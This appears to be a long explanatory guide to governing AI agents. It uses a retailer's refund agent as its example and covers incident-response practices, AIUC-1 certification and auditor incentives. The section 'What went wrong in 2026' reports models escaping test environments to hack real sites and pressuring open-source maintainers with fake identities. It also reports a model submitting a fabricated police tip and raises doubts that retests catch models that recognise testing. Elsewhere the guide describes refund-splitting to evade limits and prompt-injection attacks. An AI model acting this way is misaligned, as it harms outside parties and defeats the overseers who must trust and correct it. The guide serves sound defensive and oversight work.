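NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to write down in advance how they will respond to defined scenarios, and to have software enforce the responses automatically. An employee who finds a bad refund at 2 a.m. shouldn't have to decide from scratch whether it is serious enough to stop the agent. The retailer's plan might look like this.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
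| The agent reveals another customer's data | Turn off the whole agent |
| Refunds reach the daily ceiling | The payment system turns off the refund tool; the agent can still answer questions |
| The payment system refuses ten refund requests in an hour | The agent drafts refunds, and an employee sends them |
| The share of refused claims doubles | An employee reads a sample the same day |

The two middle responses leave the agent partly working. A retailer will be reluctant to turn everything off on a busy Saturday, but may act sooner if it has a milder option. AIUC similarly wants staff to be able to pause or constrain an agent, withdraw its access or move it to a safe state, and wants companies to test that these controls work.

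Without the test, people may discover too late that they can't reach the controls. When an agent kept deleting email belonging to Meta's director of AI safety, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to rush to the computer where it was running, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The retailer could, without warning, ask someone on the night shift to turn off the refund tool from home and time how long it takes.

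Turning off the refund tool shouldn't erase the agent's memory or the conversation in progress, since investigators will need both. Before restarting the agent, the retailer should do more than wait for the alerts to stop. The agencies advise verifying and strengthening the limits on an agent before it resumes work, and Johnson reports that they want senior executives involved in decisions to pause or restart. At the retailer, a manager who doesn't have to clear the backlog of claims would probably make a better decision than the employee who does.

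### What went wrong in 2026

The most serious incidents of the year happened while developers were testing their own models. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Johnson writes that many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened.

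Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its agentic system had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The breach resulted from an experiment at OpenAI. Two agents were undergoing security testing when they broke out of their test environment and got online, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026).

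In the worst of Anthropic's four cases, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library and got into a security vendor's live database. The library removed the software within an hour. Anthropic wrote afterwards, "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us."

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own July tests, for which it had deliberately turned on internet access. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainers, who refused the code after an outside developer warned them. When Anthropic replayed the incident with newer models, those models started the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubts that the newer models did better because they recognised a test. AISI thinks this is unclear, because newer Anthropic models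 talk about being tested far more often in its own evaluations. If AISI's worry is justified, passing a retest is weak evidence that a developer has fixed the problem, and monitoring after release matters more.

These incidents directly affected standards. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA came after them, and several closely match the failures. For example, Anthropic's tests had internet access only because a partner had misconfigured them. The agencies now tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit such errors.

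A refund agent is very unlikely to publish malicious software, but some of the year's other failures came from more ordinary work. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym waiting list and the agent that gave away a seller's address were running everyday errands for consumers. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved killing, had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. A filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

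The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but none against submitting a form. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about scope might have prevented some of its incidents. The October practices include giving such instructions. A list of permitted actions enforced by software would be safer still, because the people writing it don't have to anticipate every action that should be prohibited.

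In several of these incidents, an outside person or system limited the damage, such as a spam filter, a code library or a developer who happened to examine some code. Deployers can't count on such luck, but they can make themselves easy to contact. The October practices recommend a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident. The retailer could offer a phone line that doesn't require an order number, since someone whose card details appear in a stranger's refund may not be a customer.

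### The October incident practices

The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA follow five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes |
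| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

The practices are voluntary, so the reporting stage creates no legal duty to report. The document is mainly for developers, but NSA's announcement "strongly" encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices. A retailer can use the preparation stage almost unchanged, particularly the advice on drills and severity scores, but it has little reason to guard against an agent copying its own model.

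The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies can be "explicit or implicit", which matters in cases like the police tip, where the agent did something nobody had thought to forbid. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

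"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If the retailer's agent splits a $200 refund into four payments to avoid the approval limit, and nobody suggested it, that could be a control incident. If the payment system blocks the attempt, it is probably a near miss. If the agent instead obeys an instruction that a fraudster hid in a photo, the agencies don't treat the result as primarily a control incident, even if the retailer loses the same $200. The attack may still count as a cybersecurity incident. A mistaken $45 refund for a kettle delivered 31 days ago probably isn't significant enough to count as either kind of incident.

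The distinction helps developers, who need to know whether a model misbehaved by itself or was tricked. A deployer needs a broader system. AIUC suggests classifying each incident and near miss by the source of the failure, its type, its consequence, how long it took to detect, the configuration and providers involved, which control limited the loss, and the company's response. The source can be the model, the data, a tool, a login, an employee, another company or an attacker. The retailer could use this system for the split refund, the photo and the kettle.

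Another criticism, made by Parnes (2026) in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, is that the practices leave the people and companies an agent harms "dangerously exposed". The document mentions affected parties in the channel for outside reports and in the practice on coordinating with them, but its advice is for the organisation running the agent. Hugging Face ran no agent in OpenAI's test, and a company in its position also needs to know what evidence to ask for and how soon to expect it. The practices are voluntary, so they give such a company no right to the evidence or to a deadline for receiving it.

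Other bodies are working on similar advice for developers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, includes guidelines for investigating incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes an effort to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal standards. The institute is not seeking to make them mandatory.

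### Whom to tell

Companies may share information about failures informally or report them formally. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to help them learn and prevent harm. An incident report is a formal notice to a designated government body about an event that meets set criteria.

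The retailer's formal duties come mostly from laws that aren't specific to agents. If its agent reveals EU customers' addresses, data protection law generally requires the retailer to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The retailer must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high. The deadline applies whether an agent or an employee sent the addresses.

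Even where no law applies, the retailer should tell the affected customers about the incident first, because they may be able to protect themselves. It should tell the vendor the same day, since other shops may be using the same faulty version. If money went to the wrong place, the retailer's payment provider may still be able to recover some of it. Near misses are also worth reporting to the vendor, because a trick that this retailer's $50 cap blocked could succeed at a shop without a cap.

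The retailer should write these contacts down before it needs them. Most organisations with a good plan for cyberattacks haven't updated it for AI, according to Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, who recommends the incident response framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as a starting point. (AIUC-1 also asks for written failure plans.)

### Developers, deployers and users

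An incident involving an agent is hard to investigate when each company has only part of the evidence. Suppose the refund agent starts accepting claims that are weeks too late, and no company can find the cause alone. The retailer can see that refunds have risen. The vendor has the conversation logs and knows that the instructions haven't changed. The model developer knows that it updated the model on Monday, but it has never seen the retailer's refund policy and has received no other complaints.

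At NIST's May workshop on incidents, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) described AI failures as closely tied to the setting, data and model components involved. NIST's report on the workshop, IR 8621, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and examines gaps in how organisations prepare and respond. NIST's areas for future work include monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing incident information, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. NIST may also produce new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

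NIST's plans are unlikely to help a retailer much with a faulty refund agent. In its workshop slides, NIST proposed starting with two pieces of work. One would update its advice on cyberattacks against AI. The other would cover malfunction as well as misuse, but with particular attention to national security and public safety.

Until better guidance exists, the retailer can settle the most important questions in its contract with the vendor. The vendor should promise to give notice before the model changes, provide the conversation logs within a day of an incident, and name someone who can be reached by phone at night. The vendor needs similar promises from the model developer. Customers aren't party to these contracts, so the retailer should give them a simple way to report a mistake and have an employee review it.

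### Changes that should trigger retesting

An incident or near miss is one reason to test an agent again. AIUC gives the FSB many others, and the table applies the main ones to the refund agent.

| What changed | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor moves to a new version | Everything, with fresh claims |
| Instructions or rules | The claim period rises from 30 days to 60 | Claims on either side of the new limit, and a sample of the rest |
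| Data | The order database adds a new supplier's records | Whether the agent reads them correctly |
| Tools | The agent can now issue store credit | Correct use of the tool, its limits and planted instructions |
| Permissions | The refund cap rises from $50 to $100 | The cap, the maximum loss and the pass mark |
| Memory | The agent remembers customers between visits | False claims that persist, and leaks between customers |
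| Human oversight | The approver gets a new screen | Whether the approver catches fake bad claims |
| Use | The retailer starts selling in another country | Claims in the new language and under the new consumer law |
| Threats | Another shop reports a new trick | That trick and variations on it |

AIUC prefers targeted retesting to a full repeat if the company can show that a change doesn't affect the rest of the system. This is fairly easy to show for a new refund cap, which ordinary software enforces, but very hard for a new model, because an update that makes the agent more polite might also make it more likely to accept a false story.

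A company may also learn that one of its assumptions was wrong all along. Brinsa argues that a company should reopen an agent's approval if the agent turns out to have internet access nobody knew about, even though the model hasn't changed. The retailer should do the same if it discovers, for example, that the payment system has never enforced the hourly limit.

Some changes will happen without notice. To catch them, the retailer can run the same 50 test claims every night in a copy of its systems and compare the results with the previous night's. Fifty claims are far too few to detect a rare fault, but they should reveal a change that affects one claim in ten. The retailer could then stop the refunds that morning and ask the vendor what it had changed.

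## Certifying an agent under AIUC-1

So far the retailer has done its own testing and monitoring. It may be able to skip some of that work if its vendor has a certificate under AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025. To get one, the vendor has to show an outside auditor its safeguards and let testers try to make the agent misbehave. How useful the certificate is to the retailer depends on what the standard requires and which agent the vendor submitted.

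AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter and keeps the current wording in a public registry on its website. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's July response to the FSB draft of the same name, includes the full text of the 15 July 2026 release.

### The six groups of requirements

The July release has 51 live requirements in six groups.

| Group | Requirements | Example for the refund agent |
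|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Keep each shop's data away from other shops |
| B. Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authority |
| C. Safety | 12 | Refuse requests outside the agent's job |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Name a person who approves each kind of change |
| F. Society | 2 | Prevent use of the agent in cyberattacks |

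In the data group, A003 requires the vendor to limit the data an agent can reach according to its task, its role and the user's role. An order lookup that returns only the signed-in customer's orders would be good evidence of this. A005 matters because the vendor serves many shops, and one shop's customer data shouldn't appear in another shop's chat. A008 covers passwords and access keys. One suggested safeguard is to fetch a key only when a tool needs it, so that the model never holds the key and a fraudster can't trick the agent into revealing it.

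The security group includes the main attack test, B001, which requires testers to attack the agent at least quarterly using methods such as prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls. The vendor must give each weakness an owner and a deadline. B006 requires technical restrictions that limit the agent to approved services, and alerts when it tries to go beyond them.

In the safety group, C001 requires the vendor to have a risk taxonomy, which is a list of what could go wrong with the agent, graded by severity. C004 covers requests outside the agent's job, such as a customer asking the refund agent for medical advice. C010 to C012 require outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs and any other high risks in the taxonomy.

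The reliability group is short but probably the most useful to the retailer. D001 and D002 cover invented facts, such as a nonexistent 60-day return period, and D003 and D004 cover tool calls.

Accountability is the largest group and mostly involves documents. The vendor writes separate failure plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and invented facts that cost customers a lot of money. Under E004, it also lists which changes to the agent need approval. AIUC's list includes choosing a different model and making material changes to the instructions. For other changes, AIUC gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of what counts as material. A 10% threshold is generous for an agent that handles money. An update that cut the share of claims decided correctly from 98% to 90% would stay under it, but would raise the retailer's mistakes on 400 claims a week from 8 to 40.

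The society group covers misuse of the agent for cyberattacks (F001) and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (F002).

### Mandatory and optional controls

Each requirement has one or more controls, which AIUC divides into "shoulds" and "mays". The mays correspond to what AIUC elsewhere calls supplemental controls, which are optional for vendors. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing from a firm that helps companies get certified, gives 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, though revisions change the count.

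Some whole requirements are optional too. AIUC's response to the FSB names at least five: flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007), monitoring outputs across the risk categories (C008), letting users stop or redirect the agent (C009), running a quality management system (E013) and documenting the system for outsiders (E017).

The first step, scoping, determines which requirements apply, based on the agent's capabilities, its architecture and where it will work. Requirement B010, for instance, covers writing secure code, so it should not apply to an agent that only handles refunds.

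Several safeguards the retailer would want are optional under AIUC-1: a separate, verifiable identity for each agent, human approval of sensitive actions, and a log of the full chain of events behind an action. AIUC's advice to the FSB about banks is stricter than the minimum for its own certificate. It says that every agent should have its own identity, companies should keep full execution records, and staff should be able to pause an agent.

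Leaving human approval optional is defensible, because a vendor whose agent summarises meetings gains little from an approval screen, and the mandatory controls include logs of tool calls and alerts about forbidden actions. But two vendors can hold the same certificate when only one of their agents asks a person before making a payment, so a buyer needs to know which optional controls the vendor adopted.

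### From scope to renewal

Certification works roughly as follows.

1. The vendor chooses the agent, and scoping determines which requirements apply to it.
2. The vendor gathers evidence, such as policies, system settings, logs and records of its own tests.
3. An accredited audit firm checks that evidence against the controls.
4. AIUC tests the agent itself, with attacks as well as ordinary requests that might produce mistakes.
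5. AIUC reviews the audit and the test results, then issues the certificate.
6. AIUC repeats technical tests at least every three months.
7. After a year, the vendor goes through a new audit and a new round of tests.

Schellman, a US accounting firm that specialises in security audits, was the first accredited auditor. BSI, the British standards company, describes its part as an "Operational Controls Audit" that covers governance, policies, processes and controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Sensiba, another US accounting firm, first held provisional accreditation and announced full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026).

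The audit and the tests produce different kinds of evidence. An auditor can confirm that the vendor has set a $50 refund cap, while a tester can request a $51 refund and see whether the agent issues it. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents, so it has a financial interest at each stage.

The July text sets no maximum failure rate for any of these tests. The vendor has to document the results and what it did about them. An agent can therefore fail some tests and still be certified, and the retailer can't use the certificate to estimate how many wrong refunds the agent will make.

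Vendors that also want a SOC 2 report may soon be able to combine that work with AIUC-1 certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that AICPA had partnered with AIUC to offer a review of business risks from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), a guide for accountants, describes the review as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The offering is still in a pilot phase. The full launch should come in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

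### An unauthorised refund, control by control

AIUC cites four controls under D003 and one test under D004 for its example of an unauthorised refund. Applying them to the retailer's agent would produce the following evidence.

| Control | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1, tool authorisation and validation | Settings that permit two tools and check each order number and amount | The checks may omit something, such as the destination account |
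| D003.2, rate or transaction limits | Settings that show a $50 cap and ten refunds an hour | AIUC doesn't say how high a cap can be |
| D003.3, tool-call records | A log of requests, including rejected ones | Someone has to read it, and the money may have gone |
| D003.4, human approval (optional) | Approval rules, and records of who approved what | The approver may not read the request |
| D004.1, outside test of tool calls | A report of attempted unauthorised actions and their results | The testers may not think of the trick that a fraudster later uses |

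Suppose a fraudster signs in to his own account and asks for a $180 refund on a stranger's order. Under D003.1, the software compares the order with the account and rejects the request. If that check is faulty, the $50 cap under D003.2 still blocks the payment. The log under D003.3 records the attempt, so an employee can see that somebody is probing the system. The tester under D004.1 should already have tried something similar and found the faulty check.

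AIUC-1 improves on ISO/IEC 42001, under which the retailer could pass an audit without anyone trying to trick the agent. The controls work in different ways, so a single mistake in the settings won't necessarily cost money.

Now suppose an honest-looking customer receives a $45 kettle in perfect condition but requests a refund with a photo of somebody else's dented kettle. The agent uses the right tool on the right order, and the payment system sends $45 to the original card. Even if the retailer had adopted D003.4, no employee would see the claim, because $45 is below the $50 approval threshold. Every control worked and the payment was authorised, but the customer's claim was false, and D003 and D004 don't cover false claims.

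They don't cover wrongful refusals of honest claims either. But if the vendor lists false damage claims and wrongful refusals as high risks in its risk taxonomy, the outside testers have to include both in the quarterly tests under C012. The retailer can ask to see the taxonomy before it signs. If neither problem is listed, the quarterly results probably don't measure how well the agent decides claims.

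### What the 2026 revisions changed

AIUC updates the standard quarterly to keep up with new AI capabilities, research and real incidents, according to Sensiba. In the first revision of 2026, AIUC merged a requirement on recording approvals into E004 and one on transparency reports into E017, among other changes. Aguardic, a compliance software company, counted 49 live requirements afterwards.

This year's changes also extended the standard to voice agents. E016 now calls for a spoken notice at the start of a call, because callers can't see an on-screen label.

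The April revision dealt with agents that connect to other companies' software. MCP Shield, a site about the security of agent protocols, reports that AIUC extended its rules on authentication and encryption to the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. AIUC also made it mandatory to monitor outside access, because an agent may now connect to tools or other agents that nobody had listed when the vendor set the agent up. The revision also added the optional controls on verifiable identities and on permissions that expire when a subtask ends.

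By July, AIUC had added the requirements on credentials (A008) and generated code (B010). Unlike a refund agent's mistakes, a coding agent's can end up in products that other people use. B010 requires safeguards against common weaknesses in generated code, including references to software packages that don't exist. A model may invent a plausible package name, and an attacker can then publish malicious software under it.

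Quarterly revision makes certificates harder for buyers to compare. A vendor audited in June 2026 would have worked to the April release, and AIUC would normally publish four more releases before that vendor's next audit in June 2027. Two vendors with valid certificates may therefore have met noticeably different requirements, and the older certificate might not cover credentials at all. Vendors also have to keep adjusting their evidence, and auditors have less time to learn what good evidence for a new control looks like.

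Parts of AIUC-1 can be out of date despite its frequent revisions. B001 still suggests NIST's 2023 classification of attacks as a starting point, although NIST published a new edition in March 2025 and AIUC lists that edition among its sources.

Quarterly updates are well worth the trouble for attack tests, because new attacks appear faster than a committee could vote on them. The case is weaker for policies and failure plans. A written plan for a data breach doesn't go out of date in three months, and yearly revisions would make certificates easier to compare. AIUC has limited the burden by making many of the additions optional, but this means a new control may be in the standard long before most certified agents have it.

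### Who holds a certificate

The first certified company was ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents. The certified product most similar to the retailer's is probably Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. KPMG (2026) lists Fin as certified, along with the legal AI company Harvey and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable.

KPMG announced a certificate in August, the first for a Big Four accounting firm. It covers one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews KPMG's own professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material that colleagues can use, according to CFO Dive. The agent went through more than 900 technical tests in areas including invented facts, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at the firm's US operations, told CFO Dive that the tests had found no critical or major vulnerabilities. She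 also said that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

The 900 tests covered several risks. If KPMG had divided them evenly among the four named areas, each would have had 225. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 225 independent trials would still leave a 95% upper bound of about 1.3% on the failure rate. That may be fine for an agent that interviews accountants, but it would be far too loose for the retailer, which would tolerate wrong payments on about 0.24% of refunds.

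In May, Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, gave a larger number, saying that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. In November, Bramwell (2026) reported that BlackLine says it is the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate.

A count of scenarios is hard to use without the results. A vendor could run 2,000 scenarios and fail 50 of them, or run 2,000 slight variations on the same attack. None of these figures shows how often certified agents go wrong in customer use, or whether they do so less often than uncertified agents.

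### How to read a certificate

If the retailer's vendor sends its AIUC-1 certificate and audit report in December 2026, the retailer should compare them with the agent it is about to use.

| Item | Vendor's documents | Retailer's agent | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund Assistant | Refund Assistant | Nothing |
| Version | 3.1 | 3.2, with a newer model | Ask for test results on 3.2, and run its own claims again |
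| Tools | Order lookup, refunds to the original card | The same, plus store credit | Test store credit separately |
| Data | Invented orders | Real names and addresses | Check that customers can see only their own orders |
| Optional controls | No human approval | Approval above $50 | Test the approval step |
| Release of AIUC-1 | April 2026 | Not applicable | Ask how the vendor protects credentials |
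| Last retest | August 2026 | Not applicable | Ask for the November results |

Only the first row needs no work, and even that is often unclear in practice. Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that a report usually won't cover what the buyer uses if it refers only to "the agent" without naming tools, model versions and data flows.

The last row is easy to overlook. The certificate reflects the annual audit, as Zeltser points out, so a buyer who wants recent evidence has to ask for the latest quarterly retest. Here the November retest was due before the vendor sent its documents. The vendor may have forgotten to include the results, or the agent may have done badly.

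The retailer should also ask about unresolved problems. AIUC suggested to the FSB that assessment records list open findings, any conditions on the approval, the person accountable and the events that would require a new assessment. A vendor that follows this advice should have that list ready. If the vendor will share only the certificate, the retailer knows that the agent met the criteria but not what the testers found.

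The certificate can still save the retailer time on any point where the documents match. The retailer probably doesn't need to repeat hundreds of general prompt injection attacks that AIUC ran on the same version last month, and can use that time to check claims about its own products and rules.

The retailer could in principle have its own configured agent certified, much as KPMG did with an agent it built and uses. That would close most of the gaps in the table, but it would be out of proportion to the risk for a shop with one agent and a $50 cap. Tahirkheli says that not every agent needs a certificate and advises companies to base the decision on an agent's purpose, authority, access and potential impact.

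### Can a vendor choose an easy test?

AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to submit. Zeltser criticizes this and adds that the vendor also decides which tools, data flows and setting the audit covers. For example, a vendor with ten agents could certify only the one that answers questions about opening hours, then display the badge on a web page that advertises all ten.

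Companies can limit the scope of a SOC 2 report in a similar way, and a narrow scope does no harm if the buyer can see it. KPMG, for example, named the one agent its certificate covers. Buyers who go through the comparison above, rather than only looking for the badge, will catch most attempts to present a certificate as covering more than it does.

The vendor's influence over the risk taxonomy is harder to spot. Under C011, C012, D002 and D004, the taxonomy helps determine what the outside testers examine. A vendor that leaves out wrongful refusals, by oversight or by choice, can end up being tested on less. AIUC partly guards against this by asking vendors, in C001, to align the taxonomy with outside frameworks. Some tests also have a fixed subject whatever the vendor writes. For example, D004 always covers unauthorised actions. So a vendor can't easily avoid being tested for the worst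 payment errors, but it may well avoid being tested on the quality of its agent's decisions.

Zeltser is also concerned that vendors can satisfy requirements in the safety and society groups with documents alone. The text only partly supports this for the safety group. A vendor can meet the taxonomy requirement with a document, but C010 to C012 require outside testing every quarter.

In AIUC-1's society group, requirement F001 covers cyberattacks and F002 covers weapons. The mandatory control for each is a set of test results from the model's developer on the model's capabilities in that area. Blocking or monitoring misuse in the vendor's own product is optional, so a vendor can meet both requirements with the developer's test results alone.

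Relying on the developer's tests makes sense for weapons, because a company that sells refund software doesn't know how to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents and the developer does. It makes less sense for cyberattacks, because an agent's tools affect what it can do. A model that can only describe a break-in is less dangerous than the same model with a command line and internet access, and the developer may never have tested it with the vendor's tools. Anthropic also admitted this year that its audits before release had given no warning of a model's attacks, which is another reason not to rely on the developer alone.

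Paperwork can also satisfy a requirement in the data group. A004 is about preventing AI systems from leaking trade secrets, but its only mandatory control is guidance for users, such as telling employees not to type secrets into the agent. Software that checks the agent's output for secrets is optional. The failure plans in the accountability group have a similar weakness, since none of their controls calls for a drill. A certified vendor could have a well-written plan that nobody has ever tried to carry out.

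The retailer can accept most of this because its agent has no command line and it can ask the vendor to join its own night-time drill. A company buying a coding agent has more reason to worry, and should ask whether the vendor adopted the optional controls under F001 and how they performed when tested.

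## Auditor independence and insurance

The retailer can check what its vendor's AIUC-1 certificate covers, but it can't watch the tests or question the auditor, so it has to trust the people who did the work. AIUC is involved in nearly all of that work. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes possible.

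### The case against combining these roles

AIUC earns more when more vendors get certified. In a November 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist confirmed that a vendor pays a five- or six-figure sum each year. A vendor that fails may not come back. AIUC has also raised $40 million (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*), and its investors presumably want it to grow.

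In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser calls this chain of incentives his most important concern about AIUC-1. He reports that another critic, Zack Korman, sees conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser considers credit rating the closest precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. An issuer that disliked one agency's opinion could also go to another.

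Only AIUC issues AIUC-1 certificates, but vendors choose their own auditors, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser notes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. Speed is a selling point for AIUC-1 too. ElevenLabs, the voice-agent company, tells customers who build on its platform that they can get certified in weeks, and says one did so in four.

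The audit firm Schellman says it works only as an independent assessor and never as a consultant. That removes one conflict of interest, though Schellman still needs vendors to hire it again next year. AIUC separates the two roles less strictly. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani said in an interview that one early customer had only two or three employees, so AIUC helped it put the required security measures in place and fix the problems found in testing. AIUC may therefore judge safeguards it helped to build.

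Zeltser gives no example of an agent that AIUC wrongly certified. His argument is about what the arrangement encourages.

### What AIUC loses when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders reply that the rating agencies had only their reputation at stake, whereas AIUC would also lose money on insurance if it certified bad agents. How much it would lose depends on who pays the claims.

Established insurers pay the claims on AIUC's policies. Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, designing and selling policies on behalf of insurers, who would pay it according to their profit on those policies. After a year of large claims, AIUC would earn little or nothing, and Kvist added that insurers would stop working with it. A failed AI agent would therefore cost AIUC only commission and perhaps future business.

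Suppose AIUC receives 20% of the insurers' profit and charges a vendor $60,000 a year for certification (both figures are invented). A $1 million claim would reduce the profit by $1 million and AIUC's commission by $200,000. AIUC breaks even on certifying a doubtful agent when

chance of a claim × $200,000 = $60,000

which gives a chance of 30%. If the agent is any less likely than that to cause a $1 million claim within the year, AIUC makes money on average by certifying it. With half the profit instead of a fifth, the threshold falls to 12%. The calculation leaves out AIUC's reputation and its relationship with the insurers, which may well matter more to it than the commission.

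The reply also assumes that the vendor has bought insurance. The founders described certification and insurance as separate purchases that appeal to many of the same companies. If a certified vendor has no policy, its agent's failures don't affect AIUC's commission.

Caps on losses weaken the incentive further. If a policy pays at most $1 million and the agent causes $20 million of damage, AIUC loses only $200,000. Its commission presumably can't fall below zero, so once claims have used up the year's profit, further claims cost it nothing. AIUC therefore has a stronger financial reason to prevent medium-sized losses than catastrophic ones.

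Finally, claims have to be frequent enough for insurers to notice poor work. Suppose AIUC has 50 insured vendors, each with a 1% chance of a large claim in a year if testing is strict and a 2% chance if it is lax. The chance of a year with no claims is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, under strict testing and 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, under lax testing, so insurers could easily miss the difference. With 1,000 vendors, they would expect about 10 claims a year under strict testing and 20 under lax testing, which would be much harder to miss.

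Many of a refund agent's mistakes will never become insurance claims. The price of a $45 kettle is too small a loss to claim for, and a customer whose honest complaint the agent rejects will probably just shop elsewhere.

So AIUC has more at stake than a rating agency did, but probably not enough to settle the question of its independence. It could make its reply easier to judge by publishing its share of the profit, its usual policy limits and the number of claims.

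The AIUC founders' favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products for safety around 1900. Insurers, who would have to pay if a house burned down, funded that testing, whereas vendors pay for AIUC's.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 divide the work

ISO leaves ISO/IEC 42001 audits to separate certification bodies, and a national accreditation body checks that they are competent and impartial. In Singapore, for example, the accreditation body opened its programme for these certification bodies in February 2025 (Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*). ISO's rules also forbid certification bodies from advising on management systems, so they can't give a client the kind of hands-on help that Dattani described.

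One auditor can work under both arrangements. BSI advertises its AIUC-1 audits alongside its ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation from American, Dutch and British bodies. AIUC accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, but a buyer could easily assume that those three bodies oversee that work too.

Accountants carry out SOC 2 examinations. US states license these accountants and can withdraw their licences, and accounting firms periodically review one another's work. An accountant can't own shares in a company whose controls they examine.

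Under both schemes, the company still chooses and pays its auditor, so the conflict of interest that damaged credit ratings remains. The difference is that a careless auditor can lose its accreditation or licence, and the body that withdraws it earns nothing from the client's certificate.

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related criticism of proposals to have private organisations certify the developers of the most advanced models. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot with up to five such certifiers. LawAI would prefer mandatory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk has their own capital at stake. That argument partly supports AIUC's model, because its insurance partners have capital at stake, but it also suggests that buyers should ask how closely those insurers check AIUC's tests.

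### Singapore's accredited testers

Singapore accredits testing firms instead of certifying agents. In May, the government announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme for companies that want outsiders to attack their AI products before release (EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026)). The AI Verify Foundation runs the programme, and Chee reported that it accredited the first five firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

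The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page lists the criteria for accreditation. A firm must show that it can perform the tests it sells. It also needs a relevant track record, a commitment to doing business in Singapore, sound finances, and enough staff and capacity. Accreditation lasts 12 months. The foundation charges no fee, so it doesn't lose income when it rejects a firm. But it wants a larger testing industry and may introduce accredited firms to customers.

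The foundation gives IMDA's January kit for LLM applications as an example of what technical competence can be measured against, but that kit left out agents. A firm could therefore have proved its skill on chatbots alone. Before hiring one of the five firms, the retailer should ask which services the firm's accreditation covers and whether the firm has tested an agent that can make payments.

The foundation also warns that an accredited firm's assessment doesn't cover later changes, differences between deployments, or risks from connecting to other companies' systems. For a refund agent, the main risk is the connection to the payment system, so the retailer's contract with the tester should require testing that connection.

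| Scheme | Who writes the criteria | Who approves the assessor | Who pays the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO | A national accreditation body | The company seeking a certificate |
| SOC 2 | AICPA | Accountancy regulators | The company under examination |
| AIUC-1 audit | AIUC | AIUC | The vendor |
| AIUC-1 technical tests | AIUC | AIUC runs the tests itself | The vendor |
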